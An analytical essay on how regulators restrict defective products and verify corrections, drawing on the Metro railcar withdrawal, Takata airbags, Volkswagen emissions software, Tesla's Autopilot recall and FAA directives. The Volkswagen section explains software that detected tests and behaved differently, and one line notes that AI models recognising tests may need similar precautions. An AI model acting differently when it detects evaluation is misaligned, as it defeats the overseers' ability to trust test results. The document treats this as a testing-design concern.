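
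By February 2023, maintenance staff had found 83 axles whose wheels had moved outside the limits, 26 of them after Metro introduced a better gauge and procedure in May 2022. WMSC (2024) reported that wheels were still moving but that Metro was removing them before they caused a derailment. Bringing cars back in stages also gave Metro information it could not have gotten from a parked fleet, because wheels creep only when trains run.

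### Cars that their owners must not drive

Restricting use can be harder on car owners than on airlines or transit agencies, which can rearrange their timetables, because many households have only one car. In June 2025, after a Takata airbag killed a driver in Reims, the French government ordered owners to stop driving about 800,000 more cars with the company's airbags, bringing the total to 1.7 million. The inflators in these airbags can burst in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people inside.

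The replacement airbag was free, but owners still had to get to work while they waited for a part and an appointment. If the average owner waited 30 days and lost the equivalent of €20 a day, the total cost would be about €1 billion. The burden also has little to do with each driver's risk. Someone who drives 20 kilometres a week is much less likely to set off the airbag than someone who drives 500, but both must stop driving. A limit on distance would be fairer, but the police could hardly enforce it. Even a complete ban is hard to enforce on people who have no other way to travel, so a stop-drive order may remove much less risk than grounding an airline's fleet.

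### Whether withdrawal is worth the cost

People who lose a train service may drive instead, which is usually more dangerous. Suppose the Metro withdrawal had moved 50,000 eight-mile trips a day onto the roads. At half a death per 100 million passenger-miles, roughly the American rate for cars, the extra driving would cause about one death in the 17 months Metro took to restore full service. If a serious derailment would kill 20 people, the withdrawal would have to lower the chance of one by more than 5 percentage points to save lives overall.

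These numbers are illustrative, and there may have been fewer extra car trips because trains carried fewer people during the pandemic. In early 2022, Metro carried about 45 passengers per railcar, compared with 120 before the pandemic, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA to focus on root cause analysis before returning 7000-series cars*. A 5% chance was plausible in October 2021, when one railcar had just derailed three times and nobody knew how many others were close to derailing. Once Metro could measure the wheels daily and reliably keep bad railcars out of service, the remaining risk was much lower, and the same calculation favoured bringing the trains back.

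Milder restrictions have failed badly when regulators or operators assumed they worked. The FAA relied on new instructions for pilots after the first 737 MAX crash, and a second crash followed within five months. At Metro, managers kept the wheel problem off an internal list of urgent issues partly because they thought inspections were controlling it. No one had shown in either case that the restriction removed enough of the risk.

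This record is biased, though, because investigators write long reports about instructions that failed and rarely write about those that worked. Regulators should have a mild restriction tested before relying on it. An airline can put crews in a simulator without telling them which failure to expect, and count how many respond correctly. Until such results exist, a regulator should assume that the instruction removes only a small part of the risk. If the remaining risk is too high, withdrawal is safer, at least for the days or weeks needed to collect data.

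### What must be shown before a restriction ends

For some defects, one check of each unit is enough. An A320 could carry passengers again once mechanics had confirmed that both computers had the right software. Metro's later withdrawal of its 2000- and 3000-series cars was similar. Mechanics found non-conforming bolts on 32 of the 102 cars they had inspected, according to Mass Transit's *Most of WMATA Metrorail service returns after Sept. 29 derailment*. A bolt's type doesn't change, so a car with the right bolts can go back into service.

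A wheel that passes inspection today may be loose next month, so before the car returns to service, the operator needs to show that it can detect movement accurately, that it inspects often enough to catch the movement in time, and that its staff will remove a car that fails. The Metro orders put this burden on the operator. The cars stayed out of service until WMSC had no technical objection to the plan, so missing data prolonged the restriction.

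Regulators can also lift some restrictions and keep others. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) let A320 operators install other approved computers and software instead of L103+, but kept the ban on L104. Metro rebuilt the axles on all 748 cars with a tighter fit and asked WMSC in June 2026 to close its orders. WMSC did so on August 7, after further checks of its own, but its *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026) required Metro to keep the improved measurements and the rules for isolating bad axles as a permanent part of maintenance.

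## Testing whether the correction works

Before closing a case, a regulator has to establish that the correction has been installed, that it removes the defect, and that it has not created a new one. Each needs its own evidence. When mechanics put the older software back on the A320s, the part numbers proved that it was installed, but not that it could withstand a solar flare. For that, the regulators relied on Airbus's analysis and on airlines' earlier flights with the same software. Regulators may be tempted to stop after checking installation because it is the easiest of the three to check.

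### The Volkswagen diesel re-tests

One of the best-documented failures of a correction involved Volkswagen diesel cars that emitted too much nitrogen oxide, a group of gases that damage the lungs. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the cars were not a safety hazard, and owners of the roughly 482,000 affected in the United States could legally keep driving them. The case still matters to safety regulators because the cars behaved differently when tested.

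The case began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and got about $69,000.

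For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) checked each car for fault codes and found none. They then fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five Californian routes, which included highways, city streets and mountain roads. CARB's laboratory also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test on rollers.

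| Car | NOx on the road | NOx on the official test |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not measured |

Three cars are too few to show how common a problem is, and the engineers limited their conclusions to those three. But each Volkswagen served as its own control. The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. Hills were a more plausible explanation. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit but met it on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

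Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began a voluntary recall to install new software, and in May 2015 CARB started testing whether the recall had worked. The new software had lowered NOx somewhat on the road, but the level was still far too high. CARB's engineers then devised their own laboratory test, from which they learned much more than they would have from the official test alone. They repeated one phase of the official test over and over, and NOx kept rising even though the exhaust system was hot enough to clean the gas.

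CARB gave Volkswagen the results in July. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels for sale until it explained the readings. On September 3, according to CARB (2015), Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, software that detected an emissions test and turned the full controls on only during the test. The software detected tests partly from the position of the steering wheel, which a driver does not need to turn when a car is on rollers. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

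The threat to withhold approval probably did more than the measurements to make Volkswagen confess. The company had explained away bad readings for more than a year, and a software recall cost it little compared with losing a year's diesel sales. A regulator that can only re-test products already sold doesn't have this leverage.

Once CARB knew what to look for, it tried non-standard tests on other models. By November 2 it had found the same behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. The EPA issued a second notice that day, alleging that cars with 3-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service.

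Volkswagen's next recall plan had to meet a much higher standard. CARB's *Volkswagen submits recall plan for 2-liter diesel cars* lists its requirements. The company had to label each repaired car, and the state's motor vehicle department would track which cars still needed the repair. Volkswagen also had to state how much the repair would reduce each pollutant and test its effect on the on-board diagnostics, which warn the driver when the emission controls fail, because a repair that disabled the warning would create a new latent defect.

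CARB rejected Volkswagen's plan in January 2016 but left room for a better one (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). Approvals then came model by model, and EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* records decisions as late as July 2018. In September 2017 the two agencies rejected a proposed fix for Passats with manual gearboxes and gave Volkswagen 90 days to submit a revised version. The EPA warned that if the revision also failed, Volkswagen could neither offer the fix to owners nor resell the cars it had bought back. Volkswagen therefore had a financial reason to test its next correction properly.

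### The Tesla Autopilot update

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, investigated Autopilot for more than two years. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about 2.03 million cars, which it would correct by remote software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the five parts of the update:

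- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two, meant to make it clearer to drivers whether the system is steering;
- stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs off the highway;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system repeatedly has to cut off for inattention;
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

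Tesla installed the update quickly, reaching 90% of the cars by the first quarterly report and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Those figures don't show whether drivers pay more attention with the new software.

Some critics doubted from the start that the update covered the whole problem. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Carrier Management that the update didn't seem to address Autopilot's repeated failures to detect emergency workers.

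On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall and opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and the agency's own tests. In nine crashes the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. All three types had also appeared in the original investigation.

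At its test centre, NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and compared the old and new software. It found no difference in when the warnings began. The option to start Autopilot with one pull was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks since the recall. It had also released updates outside the recall to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes.

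The test with the covered camera is narrow, but its result is hard to dismiss because both versions faced the same conditions. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence because NHTSA did not yet know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, so it could not calculate a crash rate. Even for a known distance, a count of 20 is compatible at 95% confidence with an expected number anywhere from about 12 to 31. The count would clearly show that the update helped if the old software would have led to 60 crashes over the same distance, but not if it would have led to 25.

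NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without Autopilot and with and without the update, along with the number of warnings drivers received. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants or predicted how many crashes they would prevent. It would have been better to ask these questions before the update went out to 2 million cars.

Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. According to the Sun Journal, NHTSA can order a recall but cannot tell the maker how to fix the defect, so it was in a poor position to demand more. The National Transportation Safety Board and others wanted the government to make Tesla restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, but NHTSA considered this too complex and resource-intensive. Such a restriction would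 have been easier to verify than an improvement in drivers' attention, because a tester can drive onto a city street and see whether the system starts.

By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA had published no finding and no notice that it had closed or upgraded the case. It had meanwhile upgraded a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, because of nine crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

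NHTSA has found other Tesla corrections easier to judge. In June 2026 it closed an investigation into power steering failures after a software update was followed by a drop in complaints, though it will keep monitoring the cars, according to The EV Report. Complaints are a useful measure because a driver can feel the steering go heavy. But they would also fall if most of the weakest circuit boards had failed before the update, so the drop doesn't prove that the software was responsible.

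### Monitoring after an airworthiness directive

Chapter 3 of the FAA's Order 8110.107B requires the responsible engineer to validate the effect of a correction using fleet data, and to document any new risk the correction introduces. If the data reveal another potential hazard, the engineer must put it through the whole risk process as a new case. For directives that are high-profile or deal with potentially catastrophic hazards, the order recommends contacting the office that can write special questions for inspectors to use when auditing airlines.

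Under chapter 2, engineers can normally skip a structured causal analysis if the cause is obvious and the solution clear, but they must carry one out if an earlier correction did not work. They trace the chain of events, typically in a diagram of causes and effects, and list possible solutions. The rule is sensible because a failed correction suggests that somebody misunderstood the cause, and a stronger version of the same correction may also fail. CARB did much the same when it investigated why the recalled Volkswagens still polluted too much, rather than asking for another software update.

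The engineer must also tell the review board how much any earlier corrections reduced the risk. Before the board meets, a specialist who did not do the risk analysis must review it. That reviewer can be another FAA employee, so this check is weaker than the outside review that the National Academies wanted the agency to study.

Chapter 3 doesn't specify how long to monitor a correction or what result counts as success, which is a serious gap for rare failures. If a defect causes one failure per million flight hours, the 3/n rule requires 3 million flight hours without a failure before engineers can be 95% confident that the correction lowered the rate at all. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying eight hours a day, would need just over a year to fly that many hours. Demonstrating a tenfold reduction would take more than ten years. Fleet data can reveal a correction that fails badly, but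 for rare failures engineers also need a direct test of the part or software they changed.

### Corrections that cause new failures

The FAA's order describes the ideal correction as cheap, easy, quick, completely effective and free of unintended consequences, but says that no real case meets this ideal. Acting quickly often conflicts with avoiding unintended consequences, because finding them takes time.

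A run of computer outages in November 2026 drew attention to this conflict. In the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported that rushing to patch flaws found with AI tools can itself cause faults. But most of the outages had no confirmed link to security patches.

| Outage | Published explanation | Connection with patching |
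|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 11 or 12 | A "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | A correction was involved, but its purpose is unknown |
| FAA network, November 13 | A router that a contractor installed while replacing old copper lines | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug that affected internal hardware | Unclear |
| Apple, November 17 | An internal update | Unknown |
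| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed patches |

The NSA outage is the only one that an official has attributed to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had not come back up as expected after organisations patched the PHP flaws. The NSA described its outage as routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance consisted of installing the patches. The Associated Press reported that PHP patching had caused limited outages and delays elsewhere.

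The evidence on JPMorgan Chase is more limited. Hindustan Times' editorial *Lessons on security from Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan outages* says the bank attributed the problems to a fix, but the Associated Press mentioned only the bug. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by an attack.

Senator Mark Warner went further than this evidence allows when he said, in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), that there was good reason to believe the disruptions were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. That explanation fits Clayton's account of the NSA outage, but it doesn't obviously fit the FAA outage, which happened during an upgrade of old cables.

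Microsoft's outage is the most instructive for designing a re-test. The company's preliminary report, as described in Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), attributes the outage to the defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity. The network fix had apparently run for months before those conditions coincided. A short trial on a few machines, which companies often run before installing a patch more widely, would probably have missed this defect under light load, so testers would have had to overload the system deliberately.

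Such tests are becoming harder to fit in. Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier, and the technical staff who must test and install the fixes already have other work. Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on what the delay could cost. Suppose a day of testing cuts the chance of a $1 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, which saves $15,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, the delay is worth it only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.3%. An internal archive would easily meet that condition, but a gateway that attackers are already targeting might not.

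### What a sound re-test needs

The tester should be independent of the maker. Volkswagen had a strong incentive to run only the official test, which its cars could pass. A university, and then a regulator, showed how much the cars emitted on the road. Outsiders know the product less well and can get the test wrong, as some airline mechanics did with the 737 switches. The maker should therefore see the method and data after the test so that it can point out mistakes.

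The manufacturer should not know the test conditions beforehand. A week after the Volkswagen announcement, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*. CARB told all carmakers that it would start using enhanced procedures to test modern diesels. AI models that recognise tests may call for similar precautions. The conditions still have to resemble ordinary use, or a failure will mean little. The results also need careful interpretation. The BMW X5 exceeded the emissions limit about tenfold on hilly rural roads, but that reading alone could not show whether the cause was a defeat device or the strain of the climb on its exhaust system.

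Testers should take units from service, preferably at random, because a maker can prepare a special unit for the test and customers may not use the correction as intended. Tesla's single-pull setting would have looked like part of the remedy on a demonstration car with every option enabled, but it did nothing for owners who never turned it on. Testing units from service can also reveal bad installation and wear, and random selection lets testers calculate how many uncorrected units could remain.

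The regulator should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Volkswagen's voluntary recall reduced emissions on the road, so a regulator that wanted only an improvement might have accepted it. But CARB could compare its readings with a fixed number, the legal limit. NHTSA had no equivalent number for how attentive drivers using Autopilot should be, which is probably one reason its inquiry has been so hard to finish.

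A regulator can set a pass mark without dictating the remedy. For instance, NHTSA and Tesla could have agreed that, with the camera covered, the first warning must come within ten seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel. Tesla could have chosen how to meet that requirement, and the test centre could have checked it on a few customers' cars before NHTSA closed its first investigation.

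## Getting the correction to every unit

An order alone does not get a working correction to every unit in service. The maker may refuse to act or have gone bankrupt. Factories may need years to produce enough parts. Owners move house, sell the car or throw the recall letter away, and operators with too much other work miss their deadlines. Even in ordinary American recalls from 2014 to 2018, makers had repaired only about 60% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). The share of the risk that remains can be larger than the share of units left uncorrected, because those units are often the oldest and most dangerous.

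### The Takata airbag recalls

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. Over the years, moisture and changes in temperature degrade it, so that it burns too fast and bursts the canister. The driver cannot tell that the propellant has degraded until the airbag goes off.

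Investigators took more than seven years to establish why Takata's airbag inflators were rupturing. According to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015), Honda began the first recall in November 2008 and blamed a press at one factory. In 2013 Takata blamed two other manufacturing problems. But inflators then burst in cars outside those recalls, and the six cases that Takata had confirmed by May 2014 all came from Florida and Puerto Rico. The early explanations were probably right about some of the first ruptures, but they made the number of affected cars look far too small.

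Automakers first replaced the additional inflators only in hot, humid regions. After a driver's airbag failed outside those regions, NHTSA demanded a national recall in November 2014. It also told Takata to file formal defect reports, which Takata refused to do until May 2015.

By the time NHTSA issued its order on November 3, 2015, the recalls covered 12 automakers, about 19 million vehicles and 23 million inflators. NHTSA had confirmed 99 ruptures that allegedly caused injuries or deaths, including the deaths of seven drivers. It still had no proven cause, but it knew which inflators burst most often. The order therefore ranked vehicles by climate and by the inflator's age and position in the car. A car counted as exposed to heat and humidity if it had ever been registered in a hot, humid region, even if it had since moved elsewhere.

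| Priority group | Typical vehicles | Parts available by | Target for completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model year 2008 or earlier, exposed to the humid region, with a recalled driver's inflator | March 31, 2016 | December 31, 2017 |
| 2 | Other vehicles with a recalled driver's inflator; exposed vehicles with the more rupture-prone passenger inflators | September 30, 2016 | December 31, 2017 |
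| 3 | The remaining vehicles, with lower-risk passenger inflators | December 31, 2016 | December 31, 2017 |
| 4 | Vehicles with a new Takata inflator as a temporary repair | No date | December 31, 2019 |

The first three groups had the same completion target, so the ranking mainly determined who got scarce parts first. Takata expected to make about 850,000 replacement inflators a month by October 2015. At that rate, it would have needed 27 months to supply the United States, even if it sent none to other countries. NHTSA pressed the car makers to buy from Takata's competitors, which were due to supply about 70% of the inflators for October's repair kits. But a competitor's inflator had to work in each model's airbag. In May 2016, GM warned that it might miss two of the supply deadlines because it was having trouble validating an alternative part, as NHTSA recorded when it considered GM's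 request for more time.

In 2016 NHTSA concluded, based on research by three independent organisations, that the likely cause of most ruptures was a combination of time, temperature cycling and moisture. All of Takata's frontal inflators without a drying agent would eventually become dangerous, so the programme grew to about 61 million inflators and 19 vehicle makers. NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) divided the inflators into 12 groups, with the last repairs to begin by September 2020. It also set repair targets for the new groups: 15% one quarter after repairs began, 60% after a year, 80% after 18 months and 100% after two and a half years.

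A death in South Carolina in December 2015 shows why NHTSA did not wait for each type of inflator to fail in tests. The driver's airbag inflator in a Ford Ranger burst and killed the driver. Ford had recalled the truck's passenger airbag but not the driver's, because the driver's inflator type had not burst in tests of 1,900 inflators from humid areas. Even if all 1,900 had been of that type, the true rupture rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 630 by the 3/n rule.

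### How many Takata inflators remain

Takata had to pay for an independent monitor, John Buretta, who collected data from the automakers and recommended changes but could not overrule NHTSA. Progress was much slower than the order required. Krisher, of the Associated Press, reported that in November 2017, weeks before the first target date, automakers were only about halfway through replacing the older and more dangerous inflators. *Safety agency demands meetings with automakers on Takata recall* (Shepardson, 2018) reported that twelve automakers missed the target.

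| Date | Units counted | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | All recalled inflators | 43% |
| May 2018 | 20 million vehicles in the highest-priority groups | 65% |
| December 2020 | Groups 1 to 3 | More than 80% |
| December 2020 | Groups 1 to 10 combined | 79% |
| February 2025 | All recalled airbags | 69% |

The 2020 figures come from *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020), and the latest come from CarPro's *Takata Airbag Updates and Recall Guide* (2025), which cites NHTSA data. The apparent fall is probably due to differences in counting. The 79% figure excluded groups 11 and 12 and about 6 million GM vehicles whose recall had not begun. Makers had also "repaired or otherwise accounted for" about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or 75%, by then. That category is wider than repairs because it can include scrapped cars. A completion rate is therefore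 hard to interpret without knowing what it counts as complete and which units it excludes.

Some makers did much better with the most dangerous vehicles. By the end of 2018, according to NHTSA, the completion rate had reached 96% for the highest-risk Hondas and had risen from 6% to 82% for Ford Rangers under a do-not-drive warning. The warning may not explain all of the Rangers' increase, since Ford also had strong reason to look harder for those trucks.

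The monitor found that many makers had relied on infrequent letters, often only in English and sometimes with wording that played down the danger. Many letters also went to the wrong person, so improving them could not solve the whole problem. Once a campaign had reached about 60% completion, the registration records were inaccurate for about half of the remaining vehicles. Among older unrepaired cars, 20% to 30% of ownership records changed each year. Under some state rules, a written-off car could pass from an insurer through as many as four owners before the motor vehicle department recorded a transfer.

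Door-to-door visits helped explain why some owners had not had the repair done. In the first trial, in Houston, 85% of the owners whom visitors reached made a repair appointment. Few were determined to refuse, but many had found the repair inconvenient. Where mechanics could travel to owners, mobile repairs made up 75% of the repairs resulting from the monitor's visits. These results cover only owners the visitors could reach, and some appointments may not have led to repairs.

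Letters from state motor vehicle departments were easier to send in large numbers. Repairs slightly more than tripled afterwards, with an average increase of 219%, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). But they started from a low rate. In Arkansas, where repairs tripled, the monitor's chart still shows fewer than 30 repairs per 1,000 unrepaired inflators in any reporting period. State letters are well worth sending, but at that rate they leave most of the remaining cars unrepaired.

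The remaining inflators are also getting more dangerous as they age. NHTSA had confirmed 18 American deaths by January 2021, when makers had dealt with three quarters of the inflators, and it now counts 28. In February 2026 more than 5 million vehicles still had defective Takata airbags, according to CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags* (2026). That month FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, told the owners of all its unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

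The programme may also have to cover inflators that once seemed safe. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles whose Takata inflators do contain a drying agent, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026). The makers acted before any of those inflators had burst, based on signs of degradation and computer models of ageing. Toyota does not expect to have replacement inflators until early 2027, so its owners will have to wait for a repair after they are warned.

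### The DTN60DB order

Takata went bankrupt in 2017, but the car makers were still responsible for the airbags they had fitted. No car maker was responsible for a group of replacement inflators marked DTN60DB, most of which repairers had installed after a crash set off the original airbag. Under American law, the company that makes or imports a replacement part must recall it, and the car maker has no such duty.

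Twelve of these inflators burst between May 2023 and February 2026, nine in Chevrolet Malibus and three in Hyundai Sonatas. They killed ten drivers and severely injured two. NHTSA received its first complaint in June 2023 and knew of five ruptures by July 2024, but it could not yet tell who had made the parts. Photographs and fragments later revealed the common marking. NHTSA's *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026) records the main steps that followed:

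1. On October 21, 2025, NHTSA opened a formal investigation on the basis of eight ruptures. Four more drivers died in the next four months.
2. In December it sent questions to Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, a Chinese company known as DTN. The company answered in February but did not reply to a second set of questions in March.
3. On April 2, 2026, NHTSA made an initial decision that the inflators were defective. It allowed 15 days for comments and held no hearing.
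4. On April 29 it issued a final decision and an order.

NHTSA did not have to explain why the inflators burst, because a federal appeals court held in 1975 that a defect finding does not require identifying an engineering cause. The rule is sensible, particularly when the maker has most of the technical data and won't share it.

DTN objected that bad installation or another component could have caused the accidents. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* answers this with autopsies and police reports, some of which describe pieces of the inflator in the victims' bodies. DTN also claimed that the inflators were probably counterfeits, and said it had never sold any directly to the American market except to a law firm. NHTSA replied that DTN had offered no evidence, and that the part was defective regardless of who had made it.

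NHTSA's reply on counterfeiting is legally convincing, but one of its supporting arguments is weaker. The agency noted that every one of these inflators known to have been in a crash had burst, but one that worked normally would probably have gone unnoticed. The true failure rate could therefore be well below 100%, though ten deaths are more than enough to justify the order.

The order bans anyone from selling or importing the inflators. It also requires every manufacturer to notify owners, provide a remedy and report to NHTSA within five business days of learning of the order. A company that imports parts for resale legally counts as a manufacturer. When an American regulator can't easily compel a foreign maker, it normally acts against the importer, which a court can reach because it has premises, money and customers in the United States.

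In this case nobody knows who the importers are or how many inflators they brought in. NHTSA has acknowledged that "a traditional recall is unlikely", according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The sales ban is probably the more useful half of the order, since it applies to any parts dealer or repair shop in the country. Finding the inflators already in cars depends largely on owners who know or suspect that a car has been in a crash. A mechanic can identify the part from a label that remains visible once the inflator is in its housing.

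NHTSA rarely has to order a recall. American makers and importers began 997 recalls in 2025, 88% of them without NHTSA influence, according to the law firm Sidley. The other 12% followed an NHTSA investigation, but the agency ordered none of them. Established makers usually give in before a final decision because they have a legal duty to recall defective products, a reputation to protect and more cars to sell. NHTSA is therefore most likely to need a formal order against a company with little reputation or few future sales to protect, which is also the kind of company least likely to obey.

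A company with the money to fight can also delay the order. Sidley contrasts the DTN60DB case, which took just over six months from formal investigation to order, with another airbag inflator case that is still pending after a much longer initial decision in 2024. Airworthiness directives avoid part of this difficulty because an owner may not fly without the required work. This applies even if the airplane's maker has closed down, though somebody has to devise the correction first.

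### Software that nobody installs

A software correction requires no manufacturing and is often free, yet operators leave many systems uncorrected. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully corrected only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These figures cover organisations in general, most of which CISA cannot give orders to, so they do not measure how well federal agencies met their deadlines. The report's median of 43 days to full correction presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished correcting, since most were still open.

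Full correction is a demanding standard. If a flaw affects 100 of an organisation's computers and each has a 99% chance of being corrected, the chance of correcting them all is only 37% (0.99^100). The share of computers corrected may therefore be much higher than 26%. But an attacker may need only one uncorrected computer, such as an old server that was forgotten when the list was made.

Remote updates avoid much of this delay because the maker can send the correction without waiting for each owner to visit a workshop. Tesla's Autopilot update reached 98.8% of about 2 million cars, a much higher rate than the Takata programme achieved. The remaining 1.2% is about 24,000 cars. Some may be scrap, but others may be parked out of range, have a broken connection or run software that an owner has modified to block updates. Sending the same update again can't correct these cars, so the maker has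 to find their owners, as in any other recall. The problem is greater for products that have no connection to the maker, including AI models whose weights can be downloaded.

A connection also makes the count of corrected cars more accurate, because each car can report its software version. The maker then knows which cars have the correction and which have not reported. Carmakers that used Takata airbags had to infer which cars had been repaired from workshop records and outdated registrations. But a connected car that has stopped reporting may have been scrapped or may still be on the road, so the regulator should not let the maker count it as corrected without evidence.

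### Sprinklers still in buildings after 25 years

Some units can remain in service uncorrected after a recall closes. On September 24, 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and Tyco Fire Products renewed a warning about fire sprinklers made between the mid-1970s and June 2001. Minerals and salts in the water can degrade a rubber seal inside the sprinkler, which may then fail to open in a fire. The recall ran from July 2001 to August 2007 and replaced millions of sprinkler heads (CPSC, 2026). A significant number of the recalled sprinklers may still be in service.

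In July 2025 a fire at an assisted living home in Fall River, Massachusetts, killed ten residents and injured dozens. The home still had dozens of the recalled sprinklers. CPSC does not say that they caused the deaths, but it reports that an earlier fire-safety inspection had identified them. Industry standards already call for inspections every year, with further checks at five and 20 years. The sprinklers stayed in place after the earlier inspection because nobody made the home replace them.

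Closing a recall makes sense for a product that people throw away after a few years, but sprinklers stay in ceilings for decades, and their seals keep degrading after the recall closes. For products like these, the regulator would do better to keep the recall open as long as units may be in use, or at least to require building owners to prove they have replaced the units.

### Penalties, bans, reporting and alternatives

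A penalty works best when it punishes something the company controls. In 2015 NHTSA imposed its then-largest civil penalty on Takata, and the U.S. Department of Transportation announced it along with the order to speed up repairs. Car makers can't force private owners to bring in their cars, so a fine for every missing repair would partly punish the makers for owners' decisions. The order's 2016 amendment focused more on the makers' own work. A senior officer had to certify under oath how many parts were ready, and a maker that expected a shortage normally had to request an extension at least 45 days before the deadline. Penalties have little effect on a bankrupt company or an importer nobody can identify.

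Banning use is usually the fastest way to get a correction installed, as it was when the A320s went back to older software. A driving ban is harder to enforce against private owners, but a sales ban can apply to some of their cars when they are sold. NHTSA says it once required BMW to train its dealers not to sell unrepaired recalled vehicles. But the federal ban on selling such vehicles generally covers only new ones, so an unrepaired used car can legally pass from one owner to the next.

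Eric Green, the trustee of the fund that compensates Takata's victims, wants states to close this gap. On December 1, 2026, he urged officials in 56 states and territories to require the repair before anyone can renew a registration, pass a safety inspection or transfer a title, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*. This would reach owners even if their addresses on file are wrong, because they have to go to the state for these transactions.

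A French government study in July 2025 found that fewer than 23% of drivers who learned of a dangerous airbag at a roadworthiness test had it replaced within 45 days. Since the start of 2026, French test centres have checked cars for unrepaired Takata airbags, and cars under the country's stop-drive order must return for a second inspection. Caradisiac's *Airbags Takata* (2026) reports that the centres had found nearly 120,000 unrepaired cars in 13 million tests by June 22. About 1.3 million cars still needed the repair at the start of June, and the transport ministry expects the second inspections to reduce that number greatly within two years. The method is fair only if owners can get the part promptly, and the ministry says the average wait should not exceed 20 days.

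Publishing completion rates gives makers a reason to do better than their competitors, provided the figures are right. An inspector general's report found that NHTSA's staff were not verifying them, according to Good Morning America. Owners also need information about their own cars, but some makers told NHTSA they had enough parts to begin repairs while the public search tool still showed that none were available. The 2016 amendment gave makers 24 hours to update the tool after certifying their supply.

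Regulators can also approve a different correction that gives equal safety, as the FAA does under its airworthiness directives. This helps when an airline has modified an airplane and the prescribed part no longer fits. During a parts shortage, it also gives airlines that would miss the deadline an option other than grounding a safe airplane or ignoring the rule.

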